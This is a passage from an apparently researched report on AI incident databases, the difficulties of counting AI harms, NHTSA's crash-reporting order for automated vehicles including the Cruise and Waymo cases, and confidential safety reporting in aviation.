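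Several organisations support the database. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned about risks from advanced AI, recommended $100,000 to maintain it. The Digital Safety Research Institute provides engineers and other support, according to UL Research Institutes' *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. *Funding the AIID Part 1* also sought sponsors among firms that sell AI governance and compliance services, for a one-year trial led by one such firm, Trustible. Sponsors get early access to the data and direct input into how the database develops. These firms may gain business if AI incidents seem common, although anyone can check an entry against its sources.

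The database's total cost is hard to determine. Granted AI's directory page *Responsible AI Collaborative* lists the annual income of the non-profit that runs the database as $1, because another charity reports all the expenses. With two editors and a few engineers, the database probably costs little to run, partly because journalists have already done the expensive work of finding out what happened.

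### Definitions and the OECD monitor

| Collection | What it includes | Who selects the entries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Events in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | Incidents, in which AI led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to such harm | Language models |
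| AIAAIC Repository | Incidents and controversies related to AI, algorithms and automation | Contributors |

The same event can therefore count differently in each collection. A robot that a worker stops by cutting the power is an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard under the OECD's definition. AIAAIC includes controversies, so it could list a public dispute over a city's plan to use an algorithm even if the algorithm had not yet harmed anyone. According to *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), AIAAIC is the largest crowdsourced collection of AI incidents, and its wide scope is presumably one reason.

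Wei and Heim noted in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) compares existing databases, identifies structural gaps and proposes a common format. A common format would make the databases easier to combine, but people would still have to agree on which events to include.

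The OECD explains how its monitor works in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that have AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and an event's label changes if most of its articles receive a different one. Finally, a model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them.

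The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but its monitor draws on news articles that the OECD does not verify, so in practice it also relies on allegations. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to count later articles as a separate event. If a victim sues a year after an accident, the monitor may therefore count the lawsuit as a second incident, while an editor at the AI Incident Database would add it to the original entry.

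### Incidents that are hard to count

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and describe the difficulties human editors face. One is that some harms have no clear date. In Incident 101, Dutch families were wrongly accused of tax fraud in the childcare benefits system, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts came into use. The end of the harm is also hard to date, because the accusations caused severe financial difficulties and many children went into foster care.

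An editor still has to choose one date, which under the current rules should be that of the harmful event or, in a long-running case, the first known harm. If nobody can establish either, the editor can use the date of a lawsuit or investigation or, as a last resort, a news article. The Dutch scandal led the government to resign, but it counts as only one incident in one year's total.

A single fault can harm many people. Incident 711 covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Public accounts of such investigations often lack the details editors need to list each crash separately. A simple count gives Incident 711 the same weight as Incident 8, in which Uber's autonomous cars ran red lights and the editors recorded only near harm. Incident 59, about gender bias in Google Translate, covers a fault that could recur whenever someone uses the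 tool. The editors created a category called "variants" for separate events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms, but they cannot list every mistranslation.

Propaganda campaigns raise a similar problem. Incident 585 covers the alleged use of generative AI by Kremlin-linked groups to spread disinformation across Latin America, while Incident 755 covers a single deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation) of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. Under the 2026 guide, editors can list both a campaign and one event within it if each is useful on its own, so the same article may support two incidents.

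Some harms are visible only when researchers look at many people together. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendation system reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the election. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer, but the argument for including it is that it may have harmed public debate. In 2024 the editors chose to include cases like this. Atherton and McGregor now advise editors to classify a study that shows only a statistical pattern as an "issue", which does not count as an incident, until someone identifies specific events. This makes the incident list more consistent, but also makes it especially likely to omit harms spread thinly over many people.

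In other cases the facts are in dispute. Incident 434 concerns a Tesla that braked suddenly in a tunnel and caused a pile-up while "allegedly" in self-driving mode, according to the entry's title. The records that would settle such a question may be available only to the company, or may not exist because the system did not log enough or someone destroyed the logs. Even with complete records, people may disagree about whether the accident would have happened without the AI. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect some uncertainty to remain even if governments make reporting compulsory. If later evidence removes the reason to think AI was involved, the editors may reclassify the entry or take it out.

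### Agreement between classifiers

Finding out which harms are most common requires sorting incidents by type, and people do not always sort them the same way. Annotators at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classified 214 incidents by the harm they caused. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because their cultural and personal experiences differed. They do not report how often the annotators agreed. Harms that cannot be observed directly were particularly difficult to classify, because it was often unclear whether any harm had occurred.

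Software now does much of the sorting of incidents. The AI Incident Database's automatically generated labels put 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under safety failures and limitations, and 219 under discrimination and toxic content. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses a language model to rate every incident in the database on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. This is hard to interpret without a figure for how often two experts agree, since it might be on nine incidents out of ten or on only six.

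Abraham and colleagues found that such ratings can mislead people who use them for another purpose. They looked at 75 incidents involving autonomous vehicles whose severity had been rated on a scale of national-security impact. None had the top rating of "severe", although a Tesla driver died in 2016 and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The scale apparently measured the wider effect on society instead of physical injury. Only three incidents had the next rating, "substantial", and one of those involved the navigation app Waze and a wildfire rather than a self-driving car.

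### Annual and monthly counts

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4 percent more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index. The next year's chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), reports 362 for 2025, another 55 percent increase. The annual total was below 100 until 2022.

The OECD's monitor finds nearly as many incidents in a typical month as the AI Incident Database records in a year. It recorded 435 in January 2026 alone, and its six-month average reached 326 a month, or about 11 a day. The monitor searches news in many languages without waiting for a human editor, while the database's editors check each submission and rely more on English-language media. The monitor may also split long-running stories into several incidents. The OECD describes the volume inconsistently, giving around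 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

Both sets of figures keep changing, even for past years. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the database's annual totals, warns about this. One of the police officers who misused a number-plate reader was arrested in Kansas in October 2022, but the editors did not add the case to the database until September 2026. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to match.

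Counts for individual companies can also change when editors correct errors in the database. Editors sometimes discover that two names refer to the same company and merge them, or that someone has entered a product as a company. A company's total can then rise or fall without any new incident.

### News coverage and the missing denominator

Because the database depends on the news, Atherton and McGregor expect it to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. It probably underrepresents harms to marginalised groups and harms inside private organisations or from routine administration.

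News coverage can even rise while accidents fall. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the company suspended its service. State records show that Cruise's collisions then dropped to almost zero. But the AI Incident Database recorded slightly more autonomous-vehicle incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase was small enough to be chance, but the database's count did not reflect the drop in Cruise's collisions.

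A business survey gives a rough idea of how many incidents never reach the news. In 2025, 8 percent of the organisations surveyed by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey said they had experienced an AI incident, and half of those had had three to five, according to Stanford HAI. If the same share held among 5,000 organisations, 400 would have had at least one incident, more than the AI Incident Database recorded worldwide that year. Businesses may count minor problems that an editor would reject, so the comparison can't show precisely what share of incidents the database captures, but it suggests the share is low.

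Even a complete list would still lack a denominator. The number of entries in a database depends on at least six things:

entries = uses × harms per use × share noticed × share in the news × share added by editors × entries per event

Suppose hospitals use a diagnostic tool a million times in a year, and it harms one patient in every 10,000 uses. That makes 100 harms. Staff or patients notice half of them, newspapers cover two fifths of those, and editors have time to add half of the cases in the newspapers, with one entry for each. The database then contains 10 entries. If it has 20 entries for the following year, any of these changes could explain the increase:

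- Hospitals used the tool two million times.
- The tool became twice as likely to harm a patient.
- Staff started checking its output and noticed every harm.
- A famous lawsuit led newspapers to cover twice as large a share of cases.
- The editors had more time, or adopted a broader definition, and added every case in the news.
- The software that groups articles split each event into two entries.

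The list extends Santoro's explanations for a rising count, and only one of the changes means that the tool itself became more dangerous. Several factors can also change at once. If the tool became half as dangerous but hospitals used it three times as much, the number of entries would rise from 10 to 15. A reader might conclude that the tool was getting worse and stop using it. Mistakes like this can make free data harmful.

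The right denominator for a rate of harm is not always clear. For AI in health care, Santoro considers counting every output of the system, every decision in which a clinician responds to its advice, or every patient encounter in which it is active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs. If ten patients come to harm in 10,000 stays with 200 outputs each, the rate is one in 1,000 stays or one in 200,000 outputs. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer would probably prefer to publish the second. Neither would prove that the AI caused the harm, because some patients come to harm without it. Researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used the tool with similar patients whose doctors did not.

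For deepfakes, the denominator could be the number of files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which they could do damage. Nobody keeps a register of any of these.

### A public-health model of AI incidents

Epidemiologists have long worked with incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies did not know how many people had the virus, but they still had to judge whether an outbreak was growing or declining. Abraham and colleagues, who include McGregor, propose doing something similar for AI. Instead of estimating the exact risk from a type of incident, they place it in one of six phases:

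| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody detected it |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are scattered and uncommon for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents are increasing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a high rate that controls have not reduced |
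| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are uncommon and mild because controls work |

A government might only monitor a type of incident that is in one of the first two phases, but investigate immediately if it is expanding rapidly. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

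The model uses four inputs: incidents from the database, an estimate of how much people use the technology, the usual delay before a report appears, and Google searches as a measure of public attention. Analysts first correct recent counts for incidents that have not yet appeared in the news, then divide the counts by the amount of use and adjust for public attention. They use statistical software to look for lasting changes in the result, and a set of rules to assign each month to a phase based on how high the figure is and whether it is rising. Abraham and colleagues found this procedure was not reliable enough on its own, so they want a panel of experts to make the final decision.

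They tested the procedure on autonomous vehicles because California requires companies that test them to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles. Counts from the news-based database hardly rose and fell with these compulsory reports, as they would if the database were a good substitute. The correlation was 0.123, where 1 means that two series move in perfect step and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it only to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

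When Abraham and colleagues sorted the months into phases using each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no better than chance. Agreement was weak partly because the database had no incidents in 54 percent of the months compared, whereas companies reported at least one collision to the state every month. Abraham and colleagues say that the test covered 85 months, but the period they give, January 2019 to February 2025, contains only 74. The agreement is so weak that a correction would probably not change the conclusion, but the exact figures may be wrong.

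The rules work poorly when incidents are rare. They classify a month as rapid expansion if the three-month trend rises by more than 0.05. A single incident after two months with none produces a rise of 0.5 incidents a month, ten times the threshold. Dividing by miles driven would not solve this. The mileage data also covered only December 2020 to November 2024, so Abraham and colleagues used raw counts for other years. For the years with mileage data, incidents per mile appeared to fall, but the decline was not statistically significant.

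The researchers then tried to show that experts could do better by reading the database entries. They left out Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supposed to be supervising those cars, and identified three turning points: the first Waymo incident in California in 2016, the arrival of Cruise as a competitor in 2022, and its departure in 2023. This does show that a knowledgeable reader can learn more by reading the entries than by counting them. But the researchers did the exercise themselves instead of using an independent panel, and they had already compared the database with the state's records. They also acknowledge that the turning points reflect where and how much companies used the cars, which may not match changes in how safe the cars were.

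Abraham and colleagues' second test used 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, for which no official records exist. To estimate use, they counted the "stars" that programmers had given eight deepfake projects on the software-sharing site GitHub, giving older stars less weight. The software detected a lasting increase in March 2022, a year before the number of incidents surged. They concluded that deepfake incidents had been endemic and unmitigated for the 43 months since then. The date of the increase held when they changed several assumptions. But stars measure programmers' interest in a project, and a person who makes a deepfake with a commercial app may never have visited GitHub.

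The full six-phase rules classified those 43 months as endemic and mitigated. Abraham and colleagues changed the label to unmitigated because they knew of no intervention that had reduced deepfake risk in a lasting way. They explain the change openly and may be right. But the label determines whether a government should regard its existing controls as working, and here it came from the researchers' judgement rather than the data. The study also found a significant fall in risk after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020. That fall probably rests on a handful of cases, since there were very few deepfake incidents before 2023.

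The model may still help to organise expert opinion, because a panel choosing a phase must at least consider how much people use the technology and whether any controls work. The tests give much less reason to trust phases that software assigns from news reports, especially for harms with no independent records to check them against.

### Uses of the databases

Researchers are the most visible users of the databases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* classifies 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC by their causes, the organisations responsible, their effects and how they came to light. Studying how systems fail, rather than how often, does not require a denominator, but the results can still be distorted if some causes attract more news coverage than others.

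Journalists use the databases too. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post saying that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later The Guardian reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Abraham and colleagues use this example to show how much demand there is for claims about whether an AI harm is spreading, and how carefully people should make them. News coverage of a database compiled from news stories may also encourage more people to look for similar cases.

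Governments have mainly used this work to design other reporting systems. The OECD built its monitor to inform policy, and other projects, including the McKinsey survey, have adopted its definition of an incident. Paeth and colleagues have advised governments and companies that wanted to set up their own databases. This is useful, but it is different from recalling a product or changing a safety rule because of an incident report. The AI Incident Database records recalls, fines and refunds, but those are usually responses to the original event and would probably have happened without the database entry.

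The database's website lists system architects, product developers and public relations managers among its users. Its checklist tool finds past incidents involving systems with similar goals, methods or failures, so a developer can look for known problems before releasing a product. Compliance firms' interest in sponsoring the database suggests that some businesses find the data valuable, but documented cases of a company changing a product because of an entry are harder to find.

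Such a change would not require reliable statistics. In one entry from September 2026, an AI tool that takes notes during medical appointments reportedly wrote falsely in an Australian patient's record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. A clinic considering a similar tool could read the entry and decide that doctors must check every note before saving it.

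## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

Abraham and colleagues tested news-based incident counts against the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. A similar requirement has applied across the United States since June 2021, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting. American agencies must estimate how much paperwork their rules create, so official figures exist for what this reporting costs.

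### Which crashes companies report

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions, which corresponds to Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale of automation. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road the whole time. NHTSA asks for more reports about automated driving because there may be no driver to correct a mistake.

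For both technologies, a crash counts only if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without that margin, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. A crash can also count when the car itself touches nothing. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the two cars behind it collide, the company has to report the collision.

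Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), companies had one calendar day to report a crash that killed anyone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag, required a vehicle to be towed or involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They had to send an update on the tenth day. They had to report all other crashes involving automated driving, however minor, in a monthly report. A company with nothing new to report had to file a form confirming that.

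The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which may come from the car's own sensors, a customer, a lawsuit or a news article. The company has to report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA therefore receives some doubtful reports by design, before anyone has determined who was to blame.

Only companies named in the order have to report; drivers and dealers do not. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) puts the original number of companies at 108, including car makers, ride-hailing firms and software companies. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

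NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal information. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three items: the name or version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. An outside engineer would probably want to see these items most.

### Changes to the thresholds

The first amendment, in August 2021, only introduced a new website for filing reports. The later ones changed the deadlines and then the thresholds.

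| Event | 2021 order | 2023 amendment | 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or hospital treatment | One day | One day | Five days |
| Vulnerable road user | One day if involved | One day if involved | Five days if struck |
| Air bag | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Tow-away | One day | Five days | Five days, automated driving only |
| Any other automated driving crash | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the car was the only vehicle involved or struck something |
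| Nothing to report | Monthly form | Monthly form | No form |

Companies objected from the start that the one-day deadline was too short and made mistakes more likely. NHTSA replied in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2021), which justifies the paperwork, that it needed prompt notice to send investigators before evidence disappeared. But it had found that prompt notice mattered most for the worst crashes, so it decided to allow five days for crashes that involved only an air bag deployment or a tow. Its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) made this change and extended the order to crashes in which someone had tried and failed to switch the system on.

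By 2025 the agency had changed its mind about the one-day deadline. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the equivalent filing for 2026, explains that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA's follow-up often did not start for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially serious crashes. In 2021 NHTSA had also defended having a car maker and a software supplier both report the same crash, since each might know something different, but by 2025 it had concluded that the duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion. One company's report is now enough unless another company has materially different information.

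These changes saved work and probably lost investigators little information. The new thresholds, however, remove some crashes from the record. If another car bumps a stationary robotaxi and does $600 of damage, nobody has to report it. If a car using driver assistance swerves to avoid a cyclist and hits a parked van, the old order required a report because the cyclist had influenced the crash. The new order requires one only if the cyclist is hit, someone goes to hospital or an air bag inflates. NHTSA's reason is that, in its experience of thousands of reports, minor collisions are less likely to lead to anything it can act on. NHTSA does not estimate in either of its 2026 filings how many crashes the new thresholds exclude.

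Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a late 2024 Reuters report that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the order for "excessive" data collection. The new administration kept it. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025), Consumer Reports welcomed that decision but objected that the amendment dropped some reports and did not meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

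In March 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on continuing the order for three more years. Most of the 14 comments supported this, but many also proposed changes. That May, in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order as it was. It declined to require mileage figures, near-miss reports or independent checks of crash reports, mainly because of the added burden. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation. The order would otherwise expire in April 2028.

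A month later the agency withdrew a separate proposal called AV STEP. According to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), companies in that programme would have accepted reporting and public disclosure duties in return for possible exemptions from vehicle safety standards.

### The cost of a report

NHTSA's two main estimates are far apart:

| | December 2021 | 2026 |
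|---|---|---|
| Reports per year | 2,631 | 9,574 |
| Hours of company time per year | 31,319 | 19,208 |
| Labour cost per year | $3.29 million | $2.43 million |
| Average cost per report | $1,251 | $253 |

The 2021 total includes 1,056 forms confirming that there was nothing to report, at about $19 each. Without them, the 2021 average is about $2,080, which makes the difference even larger.

In 2021 NHTSA first assumed that an initial crash report would take two hours. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for car makers, said an initial report took eight hours and an update about 20. Developers of automated driving suggested between 3 and 24 hours for an update, depending on the crash. NHTSA suspected these figures were at the high end but had no better ones, so it adopted them or took midpoints. Its estimate of the total burden rose from 12,539 hours to 31,319.

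In 2026 the agency returned to an estimate of two hours per report: one for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer systems manager and a lawyer. It explains that the form is shorter and that most companies have been filing reports for years. Both must have saved some time, but at least one of the estimates, 20 hours in 2021 or two in 2026, was probably wrong.

The later filing also has no entry for screening, the work of going through complaints and data to find crashes that qualify, although companies still have to do it. In 2021 NHTSA allowed 4,800 hours a year for screening, more than for any other task except writing five-day reports about driver assistance. The filing also contains clear inconsistencies. In one place NHTSA gives the reduction in burden as 30,220.5 hours, although its own totals differ by 12,111 hours. The notice for the form itself gives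 an estimate of about 30 minutes for completing and submitting the form.

The $253 figure can serve as a low estimate. A high estimate assumes that each crash NHTSA now expects would take as long to report as similar crashes did in the 2021 filing. Companies would then spend about 150,000 hours a year, or $19 million at current wages. Neither estimate includes computer systems, which the car makers said they had paid for, without saying how much.

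The government's share of the cost is smaller. NHTSA expects an analyst to spend 15 minutes each on three quarters of the reports and two hours each on the rest, at a cost of $707,828 a year, or $74 per report. This covers only the first reading, and any investigation that follows costs extra.

Filing the reports and giving them a first reading therefore costs an estimated $3 million to $20 million a year. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, the order would break even by preventing one death every three years on the low estimate, or two a year on the high one. This is a small cost for an industry that sells millions of cars. The average company with driver assistance systems would file 86 initial reports a year, which at two hours each would take one person about a month.

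The filings also bear on the worry that reporting would burden small AI developers most. Comments to NHTSA suggested that smaller companies needed less time per report than large manufacturers, because they ran small fleets and already watched them closely, whereas a car maker has to find out what happened to a vehicle it has sold. On this evidence, the time a report takes depends less on the size of the company than on how closely it already monitors its product. A small firm whose AI tool runs on other people's computers may have the same difficulty as the car maker, with less money to deal with it.

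### How detection affects the counts

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Vehicles with automated driving systems have many sensors and usually belong to a fleet operator, which therefore tends to learn of a crash quickly and in detail. Cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners. Some of these cars send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, but for the rest, the manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on.

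Suppose two manufacturers' cars are each involved in 1,000 reportable crashes a year. One manufacturer receives automatic data on 90 percent of its crashes, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 15 percent. The public file will show 900 crashes for the first and 150 for the second, so the company with better monitoring will seem six times as dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data, warns readers about this and tells them not to treat the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

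By December 2024, Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones, according to Reuters figures cited by Engadget. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more data from them in real time. Reuters' sources said that Tesla despised the requirement to report crashes and thought the data could mislead consumers. Tesla had an interest in making this complaint, but it is fair as far as the raw counts go. It does not show that Tesla's system is safe, since a larger fleet and better monitoring may explain only part of the gap between Tesla and other companies.

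Even Tesla's data leave out many crashes. When NHTSA closed its main investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla's cars mostly send crash data only when an air bag or similar device goes off, which happens in about 18 percent of the crashes that police record. A damaged antenna or a poor mobile signal can also stop the data from getting through.

The order gives manufacturers no reason to improve their crash monitoring. A company must pass on new information it receives, but NHTSA does not require it to seek more. A manufacturer that installed better monitoring would have to file more reports and would look worse in the public data. This is a milder version of the problem with engineers who avoid leaving a paper trail, because the company does not have to hide anything and can leave its cars as they are. NHTSA could correct for this by requiring all new cars with driver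 assistance to record and transmit crash data, but that rule would govern how companies build cars and would cost much more than $253 a report.

### Investigations and recalls

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. Before 2021, it received quarterly reports of some deaths and injuries, but only when someone had alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify which cars had automated features. By the end of 2024, NHTSA had used data from the order in investigations involving six companies, according to Engadget. In 2026, a commenter proposed exempting driver assistance from the order, and NHTSA refused, saying those reports had informed numerous investigations.

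In October 2024, for example, the agency opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas. It had identified four reports under the order in which a car using Full Self-Driving, a driver assistance system despite its name, crashed after entering an area with sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. Four similar reports were enough to suggest a fault worth looking for, whether or not investigators knew how many miles Teslas had driven in fog. Even at the prices in the 2021 filing, the four reports would have cost Tesla only about $10,000 to prepare.

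Minor crashes can be informative too. In May 2024, drawing partly on reports under the order, NHTSA began investigating Waymo because its robotaxis had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles that a competent driver would have avoided. A year later Waymo recalled about 1,200 vehicles over collisions with gates and similar barriers. Such crashes rarely injure anyone, and many would do less than $1,000 of damage. Crashes below that amount remain reportable under the 2025 amendment only because it makes an exception for cars that strike something.

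It is hard to establish whether NHTSA would have found these problems without the order, because it also reads police reports, consumer complaints and the news, and can demand information from a company at any time. Some of the most serious recent problems came to light without the order. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that in 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The order doesn't require Waymo to report a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, because that isn't a crash. A record limited to crashes would not include this fault until a child was hurt, which is the best argument for the near-miss reports that NHTSA turned down.

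### Cruise's incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her along the street. Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA and its ten-day update both described the collision but left out the dragging.

The robotaxi's second movement was the most important detail for anyone interested in automated driving, because it was the software's mistake and could have recurred in any car in the fleet. A human driver had caused the first impact, so a reader of Cruise's account could reasonably have concluded that the robotaxi was merely unlucky. After the facts emerged, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

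In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also accepted at least two years of closer supervision, during which it had to tell the agency how many vehicles it operated and how far they travelled. NHTSA does not ask other companies for this information. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors, its owner, shut down the robotaxi business in December.

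The $1.5 million penalty was about 1 percent of the maximum at the time, but more than half of what NHTSA now estimates all the companies together spend on reporting in a year. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because state officials said the company had withheld video of the dragging. The suspension did far more damage to Cruise's business than the penalty did.

The case supports a legal duty to report, since a company that leaves something out of a voluntary report has usually broken no rule. But it also gives reason to doubt that the reports are complete. The omission was discovered because the car had recorded video, the victim was in hospital and several agencies were investigating a single well-known crash. An omission from one of the roughly 9,000 crash reports that NHTSA now expects each year would be much harder to spot. The agency argues that independent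 verification would delay the reports and add to the burden, and that it already checks them against police reports, complaints and news coverage. A regulator would have fewer ways to check reports of AI incidents that leave no wreckage or police report.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

The public would most like to know whether these cars are safer than human drivers. The data collected under the order is not enough to show this, because it covers crashes but not miles driven. NHTSA explained in 2026 that it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to allow "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Companies can also publish their own mileage, as Waymo does.

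Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (2024). They used the crashes that Waymo had reported under the order while its cars drove 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. They estimated the human crash rate in the same areas from police records and mileage data.

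| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.80 | 80% lower |
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.68 | 55% lower |

Human drivers would be expected to have about 20 crashes with an injury over 7.14 million miles, and Waymo had about four. Four is a small number, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Making the data for Waymo and human drivers comparable is harder, because Waymo must report even an alleged injury, whereas human drivers often report nothing. NHTSA has estimated that roughly 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 percent of crashes with only property damage are never reported to police. Kusano and colleagues adjusted for underreporting, and a critic might suspect a company's researchers of adjusting in its favor. But reducing the human injury rate by the full 32 percent would still leave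 it at about 1.9, and Waymo's would be about two thirds lower.

Other differences are harder to adjust for. Waymo chose where and when its cars operated, and at that time they carried passengers almost entirely on ordinary streets rather than freeways. Its cars were new and well maintained, while the human average includes drunk drivers and cars with worn brakes. The study also counts crashes regardless of fault, so when another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, the crash counts against Waymo. The study is good evidence that Waymo's cars injured fewer people per mile than ordinary traffic in those places. It does not show that a sober, attentive driver in a new car would have done worse, and its results apply only to Waymo.

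Deaths are too rare for a comparison on this scale. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of American drivers.

No one can do the same for driver assistance using the public file. Manufacturers do not have to disclose how far people drive with the systems on, they never learn of many crashes, and owners tend to use the systems on highways, where crashes are less frequent per mile. Future studies of automated driving also have to account for the 2025 amendment. A fall in reported minor crashes after June of that year could mean that the cars improved, or only that companies no longer had to report minor damage, such as a $600 dent.

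## Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

Cruise left the most important detail out of a report it was legally required to file. American aviation also has a confidential way to learn about mistakes. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics have sent accounts of their own errors to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, promises not to use these reports against the people who send them. Hospitals also adopted incident reporting, with weaker results. Both histories are relevant to AI developers' reluctance to report their own failures.

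### The path of an aviation report

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the near miss, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

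The FAA launched the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1975. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the pilots' association AOPA, recounts that the FAA recognised pilots would be slow to trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them. So the FAA funds ASRS and NASA runs it.

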